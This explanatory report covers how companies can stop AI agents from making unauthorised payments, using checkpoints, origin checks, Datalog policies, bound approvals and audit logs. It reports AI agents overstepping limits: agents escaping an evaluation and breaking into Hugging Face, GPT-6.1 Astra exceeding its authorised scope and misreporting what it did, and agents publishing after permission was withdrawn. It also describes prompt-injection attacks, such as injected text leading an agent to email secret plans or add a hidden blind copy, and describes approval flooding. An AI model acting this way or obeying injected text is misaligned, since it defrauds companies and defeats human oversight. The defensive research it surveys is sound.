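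The gap between 57.6% and 0.2% overstates the effect, because some scenario groups contained many tasks and others only one. For their main estimate, Millstone and colleagues paired the results task by task and gave every group equal weight. The checkpoint then reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). It did better than the prompt rules in 23 of the 34 groups with usable data and tied in the other 11.

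Most of the failures involved reading. The row on forbidden changes is more relevant to a company worried about payments, and it shows a failure rate of 5.5% with prompt rules alone. That is still far too high for an accounts department, but it is about a tenth of the headline figure.

The checkpoint also stopped agents from finishing some tasks. Fulfilment fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because the policy was supposed to refuse ten of the tasks and hold two more, and the judge counted all twelve as unfulfilled. Where the policy removed some data or narrowed a request, agents completed 71.7% of the work. On tasks the policy let through unchanged, they completed 90.0%, but there were only five such tasks. The experiment therefore can't show how often a checkpoint would interfere with ordinary office work.

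A simpler checkpoint would have achieved much less. When Millstone and colleagues ran Sonnet with controls that could only block calls, narrow searches and leave out whole records, only 46.7% of trials had no failures. This rose to 100% after they added controls that removed or masked parts of a record and guarded the fields an agent could change. A company that buys a gateway that can only permit or deny calls should not expect a failure rate of 0.2%.

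In another test, the attacker was Claude Opus 4.7, which adapted to the agent's replies. On 20 tasks, it rephrased its requests for up to 15 turns to get protected data or cause a forbidden change. Failures occurred in 173 of 231 completed runs with prompt rules alone, and in 2 of 227 with the checkpoint in place.

### A reviewer that comes too late

A company could also have a second model review what the agent writes. In the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 read each message from a Sonnet agent and could replace it before it reached the user, but nothing checked the agent's tool calls.

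| Sonnet with prompt rules | Output reviewer | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| Safe and useful | 19.7% | 63.0% |

The reviewer's main problem was probably its timing, rather than its model or prompt. It read the agent's message after the tools had run, when protected data had already reached the agent and any forbidden change had taken effect. In the invoice case, it could have removed the sentence "I have paid invoice 4417", but the money would already have gone. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls and sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal. This result doesn't apply to a reviewer that examines tool calls before they run.

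### How far to trust the Redpanda result

Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, which runs a production version of this checkpoint. They wrote the tasks, the policies and the mock systems, and they chose tasks on which a policy should intervene. The 57.6% rate therefore applies to difficult cases, and ordinary traffic would presumably produce far fewer failures.

The checkpoint sometimes adds its own conditions to an agent's search, and one of the mocks' functions mishandled the combined search in 116 trials of the main comparison. In 65 of those trials, it applied too broad a filter. Excluding all 116 trials lowers the estimated reduction only slightly, from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

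Another 39 trials never finished. If every missing result had gone against the checkpoint, the reduction would have been 33.8 points.

The usefulness scores are less certain because models assigned them and no person checked them. With GPT-5 as a second judge, the rate of safe and useful completion was 54.4% with the checkpoint and 22.1% with prompt rules alone, close to the first judge's result.

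The six rules in the prompt had little effect on what the agents read and did. This result is more informative than the checkpoint's success in stopping the calls it was built to stop, which is unsurprising. Redpanda wrote the rules, but it had less influence over how the agents responded to them than over its own checkpoint. Others can repeat the analysis using the released code and transcripts.

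### Checking where an argument came from

A limit on amounts doesn't protect the company if the model pays the right sum into the wrong bank account. The account number passes the earlier test because the accounting system sends money to that account, but an attacker may have supplied the number.

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, propose checking the origin of such values. Their system, AgentCap, sits between an agent and its tools.

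1. The author of the policy lists the sensitive arguments of each tool, such as the recipient of a payment. The author also marks sources as trusted or untrusted. The user's request is trusted, as are selected fields that the application itself maintains, while free text from documents and tools is untrusted.
2. As the agent works, AgentCap records which values arrived from which source.
3. When the model proposes a call, AgentCap looks up each sensitive argument. It refuses the call if the value came only from untrusted sources.
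4. If the call also passes the other checks, AgentCap issues a signed token for that action. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.
5. A gateway verifies the token before the tool runs.

Suppose invoice 4417 lists a new bank account for payment. The account number appears only in the supplier's file, so AgentCap would refuse the payment. If the account is also in the company's supplier register, and the policy treats the register as a trusted source, the payment can go through. An attacker would have to get the new account into the register, so changes to the register need strong checks.

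The model also has to declare an intent, such as `pay_bill`, with each call. Suresh and Gao don't trust this declaration. The model chooses the intent from a list that the policy's author wrote for that tool, and the token is valid only for that intent. A false declaration can't remove the check on the recipient, so the model's text can narrow its authority but can't extend it.

Each refusal also lowers the agent's trust score. Under the default settings, an agent loses its right to make changes after two refusals or other suspicious results in a row, and all its access after three. This limits an agent that responds to a refusal by trying smaller and smaller amounts, but it may also shut down an agent that merely keeps misreading a date.

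Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections of prompt-injection attacks. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, with 949 attacked runs and 97 clean tasks. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, and they added 51 clean ones.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
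| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

These are good results for a check that doesn't try to recognise attacks. However, each test was run only once, so the results don't show how much they would vary between runs. Suresh and Gao also consulted the descriptions of the user tasks when they wrote the AgentDojo policies, although they did not adjust the policies afterwards. A company rarely has such a complete list of what its staff will ask for.

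Some of the remaining attacks were meant to make the model write a certain text, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a tool-call argument that the policy hadn't listed as sensitive, or brought in a value through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. A company would have to expect similar gaps in its own lists.

The design seems to leave another gap. If the supplier register is trusted, an injected sentence could redirect the payment to another supplier in the register. The origin check would pass because the account number comes from a trusted source. The company still has to compare the payee with the invoice the clerk asked to pay.

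### Checking what led up to a call

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records every message, tool call and tool result as an event and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before a sensitive action runs, FORGE checks the action and its whole history against a policy written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones.

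The paper's running example is an agent that reads a vendor's document, then a confidential file, and then tries to email somebody outside the company. Reading either file or sending an email is normally harmless. The policy blocks this email because three conditions hold at once: the recipient is external, untrusted text may have influenced the message, and confidential data may have influenced it too.

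For invoice 4417, a simple ban on payments influenced by untrusted text would block the payment of every invoice the agent had read. FORGE assumes that anything in the model's history may have influenced what it writes next. A more useful policy would look for a real approval in the history. In the same style, it could be:

```
LedTo(e, a)  :- DependsOn(a, e).
LedTo(e, a)  :- DependsOn(a, f), LedTo(e, f).
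Approved(a)  :- LedTo(e, a), ApprovalResult(e), SamePayment(e, a).
Deny(a)      :- Payment(a), OverLimit(a), not Approved(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first two lines define event e as having led to action a if a depends on e, directly or through any number of steps in between. The third line counts a payment as approved if its history contains a result from the company's approval system for that same payment. The last line refuses any payment over the clerk's limit that has no such approval.

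This history also contains the word "pre-approved", but as part of a supplier's file. The word can't produce an `ApprovalResult`, even if the model repeats or rephrases it. Datalog also treats anything it can't derive as false, so a missing approval leads to a refusal.

Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee that FORGE enforces a policy holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and its record of events is faithful. If an agent's code opens its own network connection, FORGE may never receive the call. The policy itself can also be wrong. FORGE lets a company use a language model to translate written rules into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues stress that the translation has no formal guarantee and needs validation before enforcement.

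They tested three uses of FORGE that bear on the argument about prompts.

A GPT-4.1-mini agent was instructed in its prompt not to leak data, but when injected text presented the leak as a mandatory compliance audit, it emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE's policies, none of the attacks succeeded and every legitimate email still went out. This is only an illustration, since it covers five trials of one attack on a small model.

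In the drug-safety research test, which involved no attacker, several GPT-4.1 agents investigated whether certain drugs were associated with certain health outcomes. They needed a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. In 15 trials without FORGE, they read label data 40 times without approval. With FORGE, they never did. All the answers were correct either way, so a manager who looked only at the answers would not have noticed the missing approvals.

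Palumbo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo with a defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs with this defence alone and in 0.9% when they added FORGE with rules on the origin of requests and arguments. But with FORGE, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks without attacks, down from 83.7%. With a stricter policy, which blocks important actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text, it completed 33.2%.

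On GPT-4o, AgentCap reduced task completion by only 3.1 points on the same benchmark. The two teams used different policies and started from different rates of successful attack, so this doesn't make AgentCap the better system. But it suggests that the loss in completed tasks depends heavily on how well a policy fits the work. A company should measure that loss on its own tasks before it decides how strict to be.

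### Will better models follow the rules?

One objection to these experiments is that newer models have surpassed the ones tested. If the next model reliably stays within its limits, an outside check may do little except add cost and refuse some work.

Some evidence supports this view. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In the AgentCap tests, fewer attacks also succeeded against GPT-5.4 without protection than against GPT-4o.

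But the improvement didn't carry over to the next version. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it went beyond its authorised task without checking back. In others, it did not accurately disclose what it had done, which is a good reason not to use a model's summary as the audit record.

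The model had also become less likely to give up on a hard task. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A refusal from the accounting system is also an obstacle, so a more persistent agent will look harder for another way to get the invoice paid.

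Even GPT-6 Astra looks less reliable on a different test. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which are made through software that others depend on. The attacks were simulated and very different from accounting work, but the finding shows that a score of zero on one test of scope doesn't establish how a model behaves elsewhere.

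Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. OpenAI's testing caught a problem in GPT-6.1 before customers received it. A company whose payment limits depended on the model following instructions would have to test those limits again with every such release, whereas a limit in the accounting system stays the same when the model changes.

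Results on ordinary business rules are also mixed. Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with long written policies on matters such as refunds and cancellations. The agents had the policies in their prompts and were not under attack. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the three models, and the chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a task.

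| Customer-service tasks | Policy in the prompt | Policy in the prompt, with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, single attempt | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline, all four attempts | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail, single attempt | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Retail, all four attempts | 71.9% | 74.6% |

FORGE blocked at least one call over the four attempts in 33 of the 150 combinations of model and airline task, so breaches of the written policy were fairly common even with capable models. GPT-5.2 gained the most from FORGE. Its chance of succeeding in all four attempts at an airline task rose from 34% to 62%, probably because refusals came with feedback that let it correct its mistakes. Gemini did slightly worse with FORGE on the airline tasks.

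*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, by Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, also starts from the problem that agents struggle to follow complex company policies reliably. It proposes turning the policy documents into code before the agent runs and using that code to check each action.

Models will probably keep improving on such tasks, but even a perfect test score doesn't prove that a model never fails. If a model makes no forbidden call in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a company that makes 10,000 payments a month, that would be 100 forbidden payments a month. A test on typical cases also doesn't measure how often the model fails on its weakest cases, which an attacker can choose.

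A more obedient model also doesn't remove the need for the clerk's limit. The company presumably trusts her, but it set the limit because it wants a second person to look at large payments. However honest she is, it would not let her raise the limit by writing "low risk" on a form. For the same reason, it should not let an agent working on her behalf raise the limit that way.

With a better model, an agent loses less time to outside checks because it proposes fewer forbidden calls. In the drug-safety trials, FORGE blocked 40 calls, after which the agents had to request approval and try again. The average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 and cost 7.1 cents instead of 5.9.

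## What exactly does an approval authorise, and when does it lapse?

The finance manager's approval should release only the payment she looked at. Suppose the agent's builders have raised their cap to €30,000, so the checkpoint now holds invoice 4417 for her. The clerk asks for the payment at 14:02, and she clicks "approve" at 16:00. By then, the supplier may have sent new bank details, a colleague may have paid the bill, or the agent may have prepared a different payment.

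### One operation on one state

If someone approves a goal, such as "settle this supplier's account", the agent chooses the payments and could include an invoice that arrives next week. Approving the call `pay_invoice` for invoice 4417 is much narrower. But the call identifies the invoice only by its number, and other people can change the record. If somebody enters new bank details between the approval and the payment, the same call sends the money to a different account.

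*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem "stale consent". In its experiment, language models proposed 1,377 valid tool calls in four controlled settings where records could change. When an approval covered a tool, a session or the call's arguments, 7.8% of the proposals had a broader and unsafe effect. A program called EffectGuard ran a trial of each risky call, asked for approval of the resulting changes, and checked just before execution that the real effect was no broader. It let no unsafe effects through. The settings were artificial, so the 7.8% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in an office.

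Locking the approval to a snapshot of the data also prevented the unsafe effects, but it blocked harmless calls. Suppose the finance manager approves payment of a supplier's three open invoices, and a colleague then pays one of them by hand. The other two payments are still within what she approved, so she doesn't need to approve them again.

European payment rules require the code that a payer enters for a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee, and a change to either makes the code invalid. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply the same idea to agents. They argue that an approval protects an action only if it is tied to exactly the action that runs and a compromised agent can't produce the approval.

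### The path of a held payment

For invoice 4417, a sound approval could work as follows.

1. The checkpoint stops the call and stores it. It looks up the total and the bank account in the accounting system, and takes the identities of the clerk and the agent from the token.
2. It adds the facts on which the approval will depend, such as the invoice's version number and the supplier's status. It then computes a hash of the whole record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record.
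3. It sends the record to the finance manager through a channel that the agent can't write to, such as an approval app where she signs in herself.
4. She approves or refuses, and the app signs her decision together with the hash.
5. After an approval, the checkpoint runs both policies again on current data.
6. The accounting system accepts the approval as an exception to the clerk's limit for this payment only. It checks the facts a last time, posts the payment and marks the approval as used, all in one transaction.
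7. If the finance manager hasn't answered within 24 hours, the hold becomes a denial.

The stored record could look like this:

```json
{
  "operation": "pay_invoice",
  "invoice": "4417",
  "amount": 12400,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "payee_account": "NL-account-3391",
  "subject": "clerk-0382",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "premises": {
    "invoice_version": 7,
    "invoice_status": "open",
    "supplier_status": "active"
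  },
  "expires_at": "2026-10-08T14:02:00Z"
}
```

Teaching slides from UT Austin use a similar record for publishing a make-up quiz. The record lists the students, the opening and closing times, a hash of the questions, and the condition that nobody has attempted the quiz yet.

The separate channel in step 3 matters because an agent may accept a "yes" from the wrong person. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from a red-team study, in which researchers attacked agents to find weaknesses. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both times, the person who had requested the reset confirmed it, and that person did not own the system.

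In step 6, the checkpoint has to send the call it stored, because a new version from the agent might differ. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and, in eight of them, could measure how approvals were tied to calls. In four of those eight, the call could still change after a person approved it.

An approval can lapse in several ways before the payment happens:

| Event after the finance manager approves | What happens to the approval |
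|---|---|
| She withdraws it | It ends |
| The total or the bank account changes | It ends, and she has to look at the new details |
| The accounting department blocks the supplier | It ends |
| The accounting department bans agent payments above €12,000 | It ends, because the new rule would refuse the call |
| The accounting system makes the payment | It is used up |
| A colleague adds a comment to the invoice | It remains valid, if the policy leaves comments out of the facts it depends on |

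*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an approval to pay invoice 4711, which lapses when the company blocks the vendor. The paper treats an approval as a right to execute an action once. Presenting the same approval again, for instance after a network failure, doesn't create a second right.

An approval is harder to withdraw when the agent has handed the payment to another agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a withdrawal may not reach every part of a delegated workflow. Checking the approval in the accounting system avoids this problem, because the payment has to arrive there whichever agent sends it.

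### Two approvals that authorise nothing together

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, sets out a general rule called commit-time authorisation. The commit is the last moment at which a system can still withhold a change. At that moment, at least one complete justification must support the exact change. It can have five parts:

| Part | Requirement | For invoice 4417 |
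|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers the whole operation | The finance manager has approved it and not withdrawn |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval are current | The invoice is still at version 7 and the supplier is active |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps have finished | The warehouse has confirmed delivery |
| Binding | The request matches the approved operation | The invoice, amount and account are the same |
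| Path | The route to the change is still permitted | Nobody has cancelled the clerk's task |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and the others apply where they are relevant. All the parts must also belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro explains why with two approvals of a change to a support ticket, and the same thing could happen with an invoice:

1. The invoice is at version 7, and the finance manager gives approval 3.
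2. The supplier's bank details change, which makes it version 8.
3. She gives approval 4 for version 8, then becomes suspicious of the new account and withdraws it.
4. Nobody withdraws approval 3.

| | Is the approval live? | Does its version match the invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, it was for version 8 |
| A mixture of the two | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

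A poorly designed program might search for any live approval and then, separately, for any approval with the right version. Both searches succeed, so the program pays the suspicious account. Every fact it used is genuine and current, but the finance manager has no live approval for that payment.

The mistake lies in the order of two logical conditions. If J stands for a justification and p for a part of it, the two rules are:

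```
Correct:   ∃J ∀p   one justification has every part in order
Careless:  ∀p ∃J   each part is in order in some justification
```

The first rule is stricter than the second. To enforce the correct rule, every part of a change carries the identifier of its justification, and the program rejects a change whose parts carry different identifiers. Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a proof-checking program, to verify that any change accepted under this rule has a live approval given at the current version. The proof assumes honest issuers, unique identifiers and a policy that requires the version as a premise. This kind of mixing has so far appeared only in constructed cases, so it seems less urgent than the simpler failures below.

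The rule also allows for alternative approvals. If the finance director has separately approved version 8, the payment can go ahead on that approval even though the manager withdrew hers.

### When approvals and payments are in different systems

The accounting system can check an approval and post the payment in one transaction only if it stores both the approval and the payment. If a separate service holds the approvals, the finance manager could withdraw hers after the accounting system has checked it but before the payment is posted.

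Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which permits one exact payment, works once and expires after a set time. The approval service checks the justification before issuing the reservation, and the accounting system uses it up as it posts the payment. If each system's clock is within ε of the true time and the reservation lasts for τ, the payment happens at most τ + 2ε after the approval service issues the reservation. For a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to 5 milliseconds, that limit is 10.01 seconds.

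A withdrawal made during those ten seconds may come too late. Shorter reservations reduce this period but cause more refusals when the systems are busy. In tests with separate client processes working on different records, about 95% to 97% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. If even a short period is unacceptable, the two systems need a way to cancel a reservation or coordinate the final step.

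### Evidence from real products and tests

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (public notices of faults) from three products: OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all 17 faults. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. For example, one product let a person approve an exact command permanently and then accepted the same program with different arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after a change, such as a rewrite of the approved script.

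These faults show that the problem occurs in products people use, but not how common it is, because 13 of them come from OpenClaw and the selection covers only published faults. They also concern commands and files, not payments.

LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause a call until a person approves it. In the version that Santos-Grueiro tested, LangChain didn't reread the approval or the record before running the call. Santos-Grueiro withdrew approvals or changed records during the pause. In 23 runs with five models, all 28 attempted changes went through without valid authority. With a commit-time check, the system refused all 28. A better model would not have helped, because the model had no turn between the withdrawal or record change and the execution.

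A similar test used OpenHands, a platform for coding agents. The agents' task was to fix software bugs and publish the result, but the owner withdrew permission to publish before they reached that step. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 still published in all 12 runs that had no permission check. In the 12 runs with the check, they never published where permission had been withdrawn, and in 11 they published instead to a test environment, for which they had separate permission. Their code passed its tests even when they had no right to publish it, so completing a task successfully isn't evidence that an agent had the authority to do it.

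The largest model study in the paper used 18 simulated service tasks. Each prompt told the model to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. An owner changed something partway through. Depending on the run, the model got no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often the models completed the task without authority when there was no external check.

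| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused the other runs. The three strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice. Only GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool consistently, checking after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Some of the silent changes were impossible for any model to detect, so the first column partly measures missing information. Telling the agent about a withdrawn approval is therefore useful to a company, but the accounting system still has to check the approval, because it may be withdrawn after the agent last checks.

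The tasks produced no unauthorised changes with a commit-time check, but that result is less informative because the check and the scoring applied the same rule.

The software, called CommitGate, added little delay. Santos-Grueiro compared it with a simpler program that received the same evidence. CommitGate's median time to admit a request was 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer, on average. The complete path, including the reservation and the write, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Neither figure includes the time a person takes to decide, which is likely to be much longer for a held payment.

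Strict checks also had a drawback. The test policy tied each approval to the whole record, so a change to a field the agent hadn't read caused refusals. In another case, all five models requested two changes to the same record in one message, both approved at version 7. The first change created version 8, so the approval for the second lapsed immediately. A company can avoid some of these refusals by carefully choosing which facts each approval depends on, or by asking the approver to release a fixed group of changes as one operation.

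### Who may approve

The clerk's €5,000 limit enforces separation of duties. Above that amount, the person who requests a payment may not also release it, so two people would have to cooperate to steal money, and an honest mistake gets through only if both miss it.

The clerk therefore can't approve the €7,400 by which invoice 4417 exceeds her limit. Her agent can't either, because it uses her authority and has none of its own. Adding a second agent that also acts for her doesn't change this.

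| Who asked for the payment | Who approves it | Accept? |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk | The clerk, in the approval app | No |
| The clerk | Her agent, or another agent acting for her | No |
| The clerk | The finance manager, signed in herself | Yes |
| The clerk | An agent using the finance manager's authority | No |
| The finance manager, above her own limit | The finance manager | No |

If the finance manager has an agent that can answer her approval requests, as in the fourth row, the clerk's agent can ask for approval and the manager's agent can grant it without either person looking at the invoice. The approval app can prevent this by refusing a token that contains an `act` claim. This works only if the company's tokens reliably distinguish agents from people.

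The app has to compare the identities of the person requesting an action and the person approving it, and refuse when they are the same. Checking roles alone isn't enough, because a clerk covering for the finance manager during a holiday temporarily holds both roles and could approve their own request. In a company with one employee, this kind of control isn't possible, and an approval only gives that person a chance to reconsider.

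An approver's power also has limits. Under the owner policy, the finance manager may release invoice 4417, but not an agent's payment of €25,000. In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for travel bookings. A customer may raise a price cap she set herself, but her approval can't override the airline's rules.

### Signed mandates for agents that shop

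Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies some of these ideas to shopping. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes it as an open protocol, and working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, are continuing to standardise it.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed statements called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers the payment for it. If the customer is present, the process is close to exact approval:

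1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a description of it.
2. A part of the system called the Trusted Surface shows the basket and payment to the customer. After she authenticates herself and agrees, it signs both mandates.
3. The merchant checks that the hash in the checkout mandate matches the basket. The payment side checks the payment mandate.

The specification forbids using a language model in the Trusted Surface. The shopping agent may prepare the mandates, but it can't produce the customer's agreement.

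If the customer will be away, she signs open mandates in advance. These contain the public key of the agent that may use them and her limits, such as which products and merchants are acceptable. The agent later signs mandates for a particular basket, and the merchant's software checks the basket against her limits. The specification recommends that mandates last only as long as the agent needs to finish, and a sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour.

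An open mandate gives the agent more freedom than the finance manager's approval of invoice 4417. But it restricts the agent much more than a goal does, because ordinary code can check a purchase against a list of product numbers. When a limit can't determine whether a purchase is allowed, the merchant can bring the customer back to approve the final basket.

The protection depends on how companies set it up. AP2 lets one company play every role, and in one arrangement the agent's provider signs with its own key instead of the customer's, so the customer has to trust that provider. AP2 forbids the agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase unless the first attempt was rejected. Since AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, the payment side should keep its own record of used mandates.

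AP2 can prove that a customer agreed to a purchase, but that proof isn't enough to enforce separation of duties. If the clerk signed a mandate for €12,400, her signature would be genuine, but the amount would still exceed her limit. A company would have to require the finance manager's signature as well.

Mastercard introduced a related product for businesses in June 2026. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that companies can limit what their agents buy and how much they spend, and that these limits are enforced at the point of payment. In a pilot in Singapore, an agent bought digital services within limits that a business had set.

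### What the approver should see

An approval covers the right payment only if the finance manager knows which payment she is approving. Many agents write their own approval requests, so she may see only a sentence such as "Routine maintenance invoice, pre-approved, low risk". That sentence, like the `risk_level` field, may come from the supplier.

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, argues that a trusted program should build the request from the real action. It should show the relevant facts, deliver them through a channel the agent can't alter or answer, and ensure that only this action runs after approval. For invoice 4417, the finance manager might see:

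```
PAY INVOICE 4417
Amount:        €12,400.00 (requester's limit: €5,000.00)
Payee:         Northfield Maintenance
Account:       ending 3391 (first payment to this account)
Requested by:  clerk-0382, using invoice-agent
Agent's note (not verified):
               "Routine maintenance, pre-approved, low risk"
```

The agent's note can still help her find the contract, provided that the label and layout keep it separate from the facts.

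Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the source of the text shown to an approver matters, using 15 language models as approvers. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly adds a blind copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the copy, but refused when they saw a card built from the actual call. Across all the attacks in this test, the models caught 30% when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card.

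With the card, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The experiment shows that even an attentive approver can't catch a change that the description leaves out. Since no people took part, it doesn't show how often a finance manager would notice a wrong account number. Some products already use models as approvers, but a company that did so for invoice 4417 wouldn't get the approval it wanted from a second person.

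Having the finance manager sign on her phone doesn't by itself ensure that she sees what she is signing. With a passkey, a common kind of secure login, the phone signs data that it doesn't display, so she relies on whatever the web page shows. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a second device added no measurable protection over a trusted prompt on the same machine.

Building a truthful request is harder for some actions than for others. Weng's prototype examines commands that a coding agent wants to run. It flagged 90.0% of 1,330 examples of misused software tools, but it also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect. Most of those marks appeared because the tool wasn't on the prototype's list of trusted tools. A longer list would reduce the warnings but let more misuse through, because every misuse the prototype missed involved a tool on the list.

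Clear approval requests should be easier to write for payments than for a coding agent's commands, because an accounting system has a limited number of operations with known fields, and a company can write a request for each one. An operation that runs a free-form script in the accounting system would present the same difficulty as a coding agent's commands.

### Approvers who click through

A truthful request is of little use if the finance manager approves everything. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points to cookie banners, which led people to click out of habit instead of giving informed consent. Asking people to approve every decision an agent makes would probably have the same result.

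If a company makes 10,000 payments a month and holds all of them for approval, its approvers face about 500 requests per working day. Holding only the 2% that exceed somebody's limit reduces that to about ten.

An attacker can also cause fatigue by making an agent send request after request. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on such floods within a run in any of the seven systems where they could measure this. Their own gateway limits the rate of requests, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals, but flooding still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials against a simulated human approver. This suggests that rate limits alone are not enough, though the exact figure depends on how they modelled human fatigue and doesn't measure how often real people approve requests without checking them.

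One remedy is to let an approver grant a precise permission that covers later requests. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system called ConLeash, which allows further calls within limits a user has already accepted and asks again when a call goes beyond them. In a 16-person study, participants chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with permissions for a whole tool, and 15 preferred ConLeash. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people catch more harmful requests with the system.

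For invoices, the finance manager could allow payments of up to €800 a month to one cleaning company, into one bank account, until December. The accounting system would still check each payment against those conditions and track the monthly total. Broad "always allow" buttons are riskier, as the advisory about permanently approved commands shows.

Another remedy is to ask only about what has changed. In Wang and colleagues' system, if one passenger's new flight costs $120 and the limit is $100, the customer decides whether to allow the extra $20, and her approval for the other passenger remains valid. The system improved safety and task success in tests with three models on simulated airline and retail tasks. If invoice 4417 rose to €12,900, the approval request could highlight the extra €500 for the finance manager. Her approval should still cover the new total, because the accounting system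 will pay the whole amount.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that LangChain lets approvers edit a call as well as approve or reject it. An edited call is a new operation, so the approval has to cover the edited version, and the company has to check that version against its policies again.

Finally, a request can show what an action would complete when combined with earlier ones. Suppose an agent splits one purchase into three invoices of €4,900, each within the clerk's limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that combines earlier actions with the pending one, so an approver doesn't have to piece them together from a log. Software that used this ledger to block actions let far fewer unsafe effects through. But an approver could stop the third payment only if the policy held it for her review.

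## Who writes the audit record, and what must it contain?

Suppose the finance manager released invoice 4417, and in January an auditor asks why €12,400 went to a bank account that the company had never paid before. The agent's conversation with the clerk ends with "I confirmed the total with you and paid the invoice." The clerk doesn't remember confirming anything, and the agent's sentence doesn't prove that either statement in it is true, because it is model output.

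The model also cannot observe the payment directly. It receives only what the tool server returns, so if the server reports success too early, a summary that accurately repeats that result will still be wrong.

The checkpoint has the token, the policy and the facts it looked up, so it should record the decision. The accounting system posts the payment and should record the effect. The agent should have no permission to edit or delete either record, because an attacker who took over the agent could otherwise erase the evidence. According to Surapani and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with.

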